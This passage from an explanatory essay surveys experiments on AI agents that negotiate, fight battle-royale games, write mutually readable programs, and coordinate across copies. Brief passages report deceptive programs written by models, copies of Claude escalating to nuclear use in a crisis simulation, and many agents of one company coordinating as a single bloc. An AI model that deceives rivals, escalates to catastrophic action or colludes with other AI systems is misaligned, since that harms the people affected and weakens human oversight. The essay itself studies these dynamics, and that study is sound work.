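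Weak buyers may have lost less than weak sellers because the rules capped the price at retail. Two strong models agreed on prices only about 6% below retail, so a strong seller facing a weak buyer had little more to gain. A strong buyer facing a weak seller could push the price much further down, towards the seller's cost.

Zhu and colleagues also found simple ways for a weak buyer to limit its losses. One is to keep its budget secret, as the buyers' instructions generally told them to. Some buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the retail price. Buyers with small budgets also bargained harder, and the average discount was almost 9 percentage points larger with the smallest budget than with the largest. A tight budget might help a weak negotiator in the same way that a binding commitment does.

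Buyers and sellers could easily avoid a loss by refusing a bad deal, but weak models didn't always do so. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in about 8% as a seller. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) finds that even frontier models sometimes accept deals that leave them worse off, or fail to walk away when no good deal is possible.

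Anthropic tested unequal negotiators in a real market. For a week in December 2025, its Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with a $100 budget, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Anthropic also secretly compared Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model, with Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* describes four versions of the market. Opus represented everyone in two versions. In the other two, each participant was randomly assigned Opus or Haiku, so matches could be equal or unequal. Enterprise DNA, a data-training company, reports that 161 items sold in at least two versions, and that Opus sellers earned $2.68 more per item, about an eighth of the average price in the real market.

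The people with the weaker model didn't notice they were getting worse deals. If they had known, they might have asked for a better model or set firmer price limits, but a side can use strategy to reduce its losses only if it realises it is losing.

A more capable AI doesn't necessarily get a larger share of the gains from a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies nine models bargaining over supply contracts and finds that the most advanced models achieved 98.9% of the possible joint gain, compared with 96.4% for mid-level models and 91.0% for the most basic. But the split depended on which company made the model and how patient the model was. Two superintelligences might likewise find almost every mutually beneficial deal and still disagree about how to split the gains.

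Patience also seems to help in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test of 13 models. Doubao 2.0 Pro closed deals in about two rounds and scored 0.55 on the test's measure of how much it gained, while GLM 5.1 took about five rounds and scored at least 0.75. A weaker model might therefore get better terms by holding out longer, if delay does it little harm.

Current models don't adapt much to their opponents. In *TERMS-Bench*, results varied two to eight times more between models than between kinds of opponent. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) finds that models can usually work out what the other side wants but fail to use this knowledge over several rounds. The opening offer and the latest message influence them more. Negotiations between superintelligences would probably be much more strategic, because each side would be better at finding its best reply.

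Specialised programs can also beat general models. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tested nine language models against three of the nine kinds of purpose-built negotiator in its tournament. Against the two strongest of those three, the language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. Training for a particular contest can matter more than broad ability, as it did for the program that beat KataGo at Go.

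Training also has to prepare a program for its rivals. One learned negotiator in the same tournament had trained without competitors, and it made far fewer deals once it had to compete for a limited supply. Another had trained against competitors and avoided this problem, but it earned less than it should have because one of its inputs had a different value in training than in the tournament. A superintelligence might be just as unprepared for its first conflict with another one, although it would be much more likely to notice the problem in time.

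### When only one model can win

In *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, Liang (2026) put eleven language models into a battle royale, a video game where players fight until only one survives. Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 of the 30 games (43%), and three models never won. If all eleven had been equally good, each would have won about 2.7 games on average, and any particular model would have had about a one in a million chance of winning at least 13.

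Price was a poor guide to success. The most expensive model cost 27 times as much per win as the cheapest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept proposing alliances and telling its rivals where it was. Root.cz's *Battle Royale AI modelov* reports that this made Claude's position much harder, and that GPT-5.4 eliminated the most rivals but won only two games. As in the three-way duel, a player that removes a rival also helps every other surviving player.

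The rules made truces much less valuable than they might be elsewhere, because at most one player could survive. The same habit of seeking allies could help a model in a market or a long political contest. So the experiment is a reason to doubt that the most capable model always wins, but we can't use it to predict which model would do best in another kind of conflict.

There is also some evidence that general ability carries over from one game to another. Google DeepMind and Kaggle's Game Arena ranks language models at chess, poker and Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify the liars. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported in early 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in every ranking. Newer models have since appeared. A ranking doesn't show how often a weaker model beats a stronger one, so the leader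 could still lose many games.

### Models that can read each other's programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested program equilibrium with language models. The models submitted programs that could read each other's code, instead of choosing moves themselves. They played in pairs and in evolving populations, and changed their programs over repeated games.

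Open code allowed some of these programs to cooperate, but others tried to get the highest payoff for themselves, and some were deceptive. A stronger model might have an advantage here if it can write a program whose real purpose its rival fails to spot. But a weaker model could protect itself by cooperating only with programs simple enough for it to understand.

Language models can already prove what some simple programs will do. Duclaux and colleagues needed proofs of what would happen when any two of their eight programs met. They wrote some by hand, and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models produced others. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, then verified them. This is a step towards the checking that program equilibrium needs, but short programs are far easier to analyse than neural networks.

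*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* suggests a less exact method, in which a language model reads its rival's program and estimates what the program will do. This could work for programs too complicated for a proof. But a rival could gain by writing code that the model is likely to misread, and a more capable rival would probably be better at this.

All these experiments guarantee that the program a model submits is the one that runs, so they provide little evidence about whether a weaker AI could trust a stronger one to run the code it had shown.

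### Do copies of one model compete?

In Payne's crisis simulation, copies of the same model fought each other when he put them in charge of rival countries. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4, and one copy had won by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The copies were separate players because each had a different country to protect.

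Outside such experiments, copies may have more reason to work together. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that large numbers of one company's agents had coordinated instead of competing. A model of conflict that counted each agent as a separate player would greatly overstate how divided they were. As long as they pursued the same aim, they would count as one player with their combined resources.

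Counting AI agents separately could make a contest look much more balanced than it is. Suppose one company runs 900 agents and ten others run 10 each, and all the agents are equally capable. If every agent acts alone, each has 0.1% of the total resources. But if each company's agents work together, the largest group has 90%. The smaller groups' chances would then depend on whether they could coordinate with one another, and whether the rules of the conflict allowed time for it.
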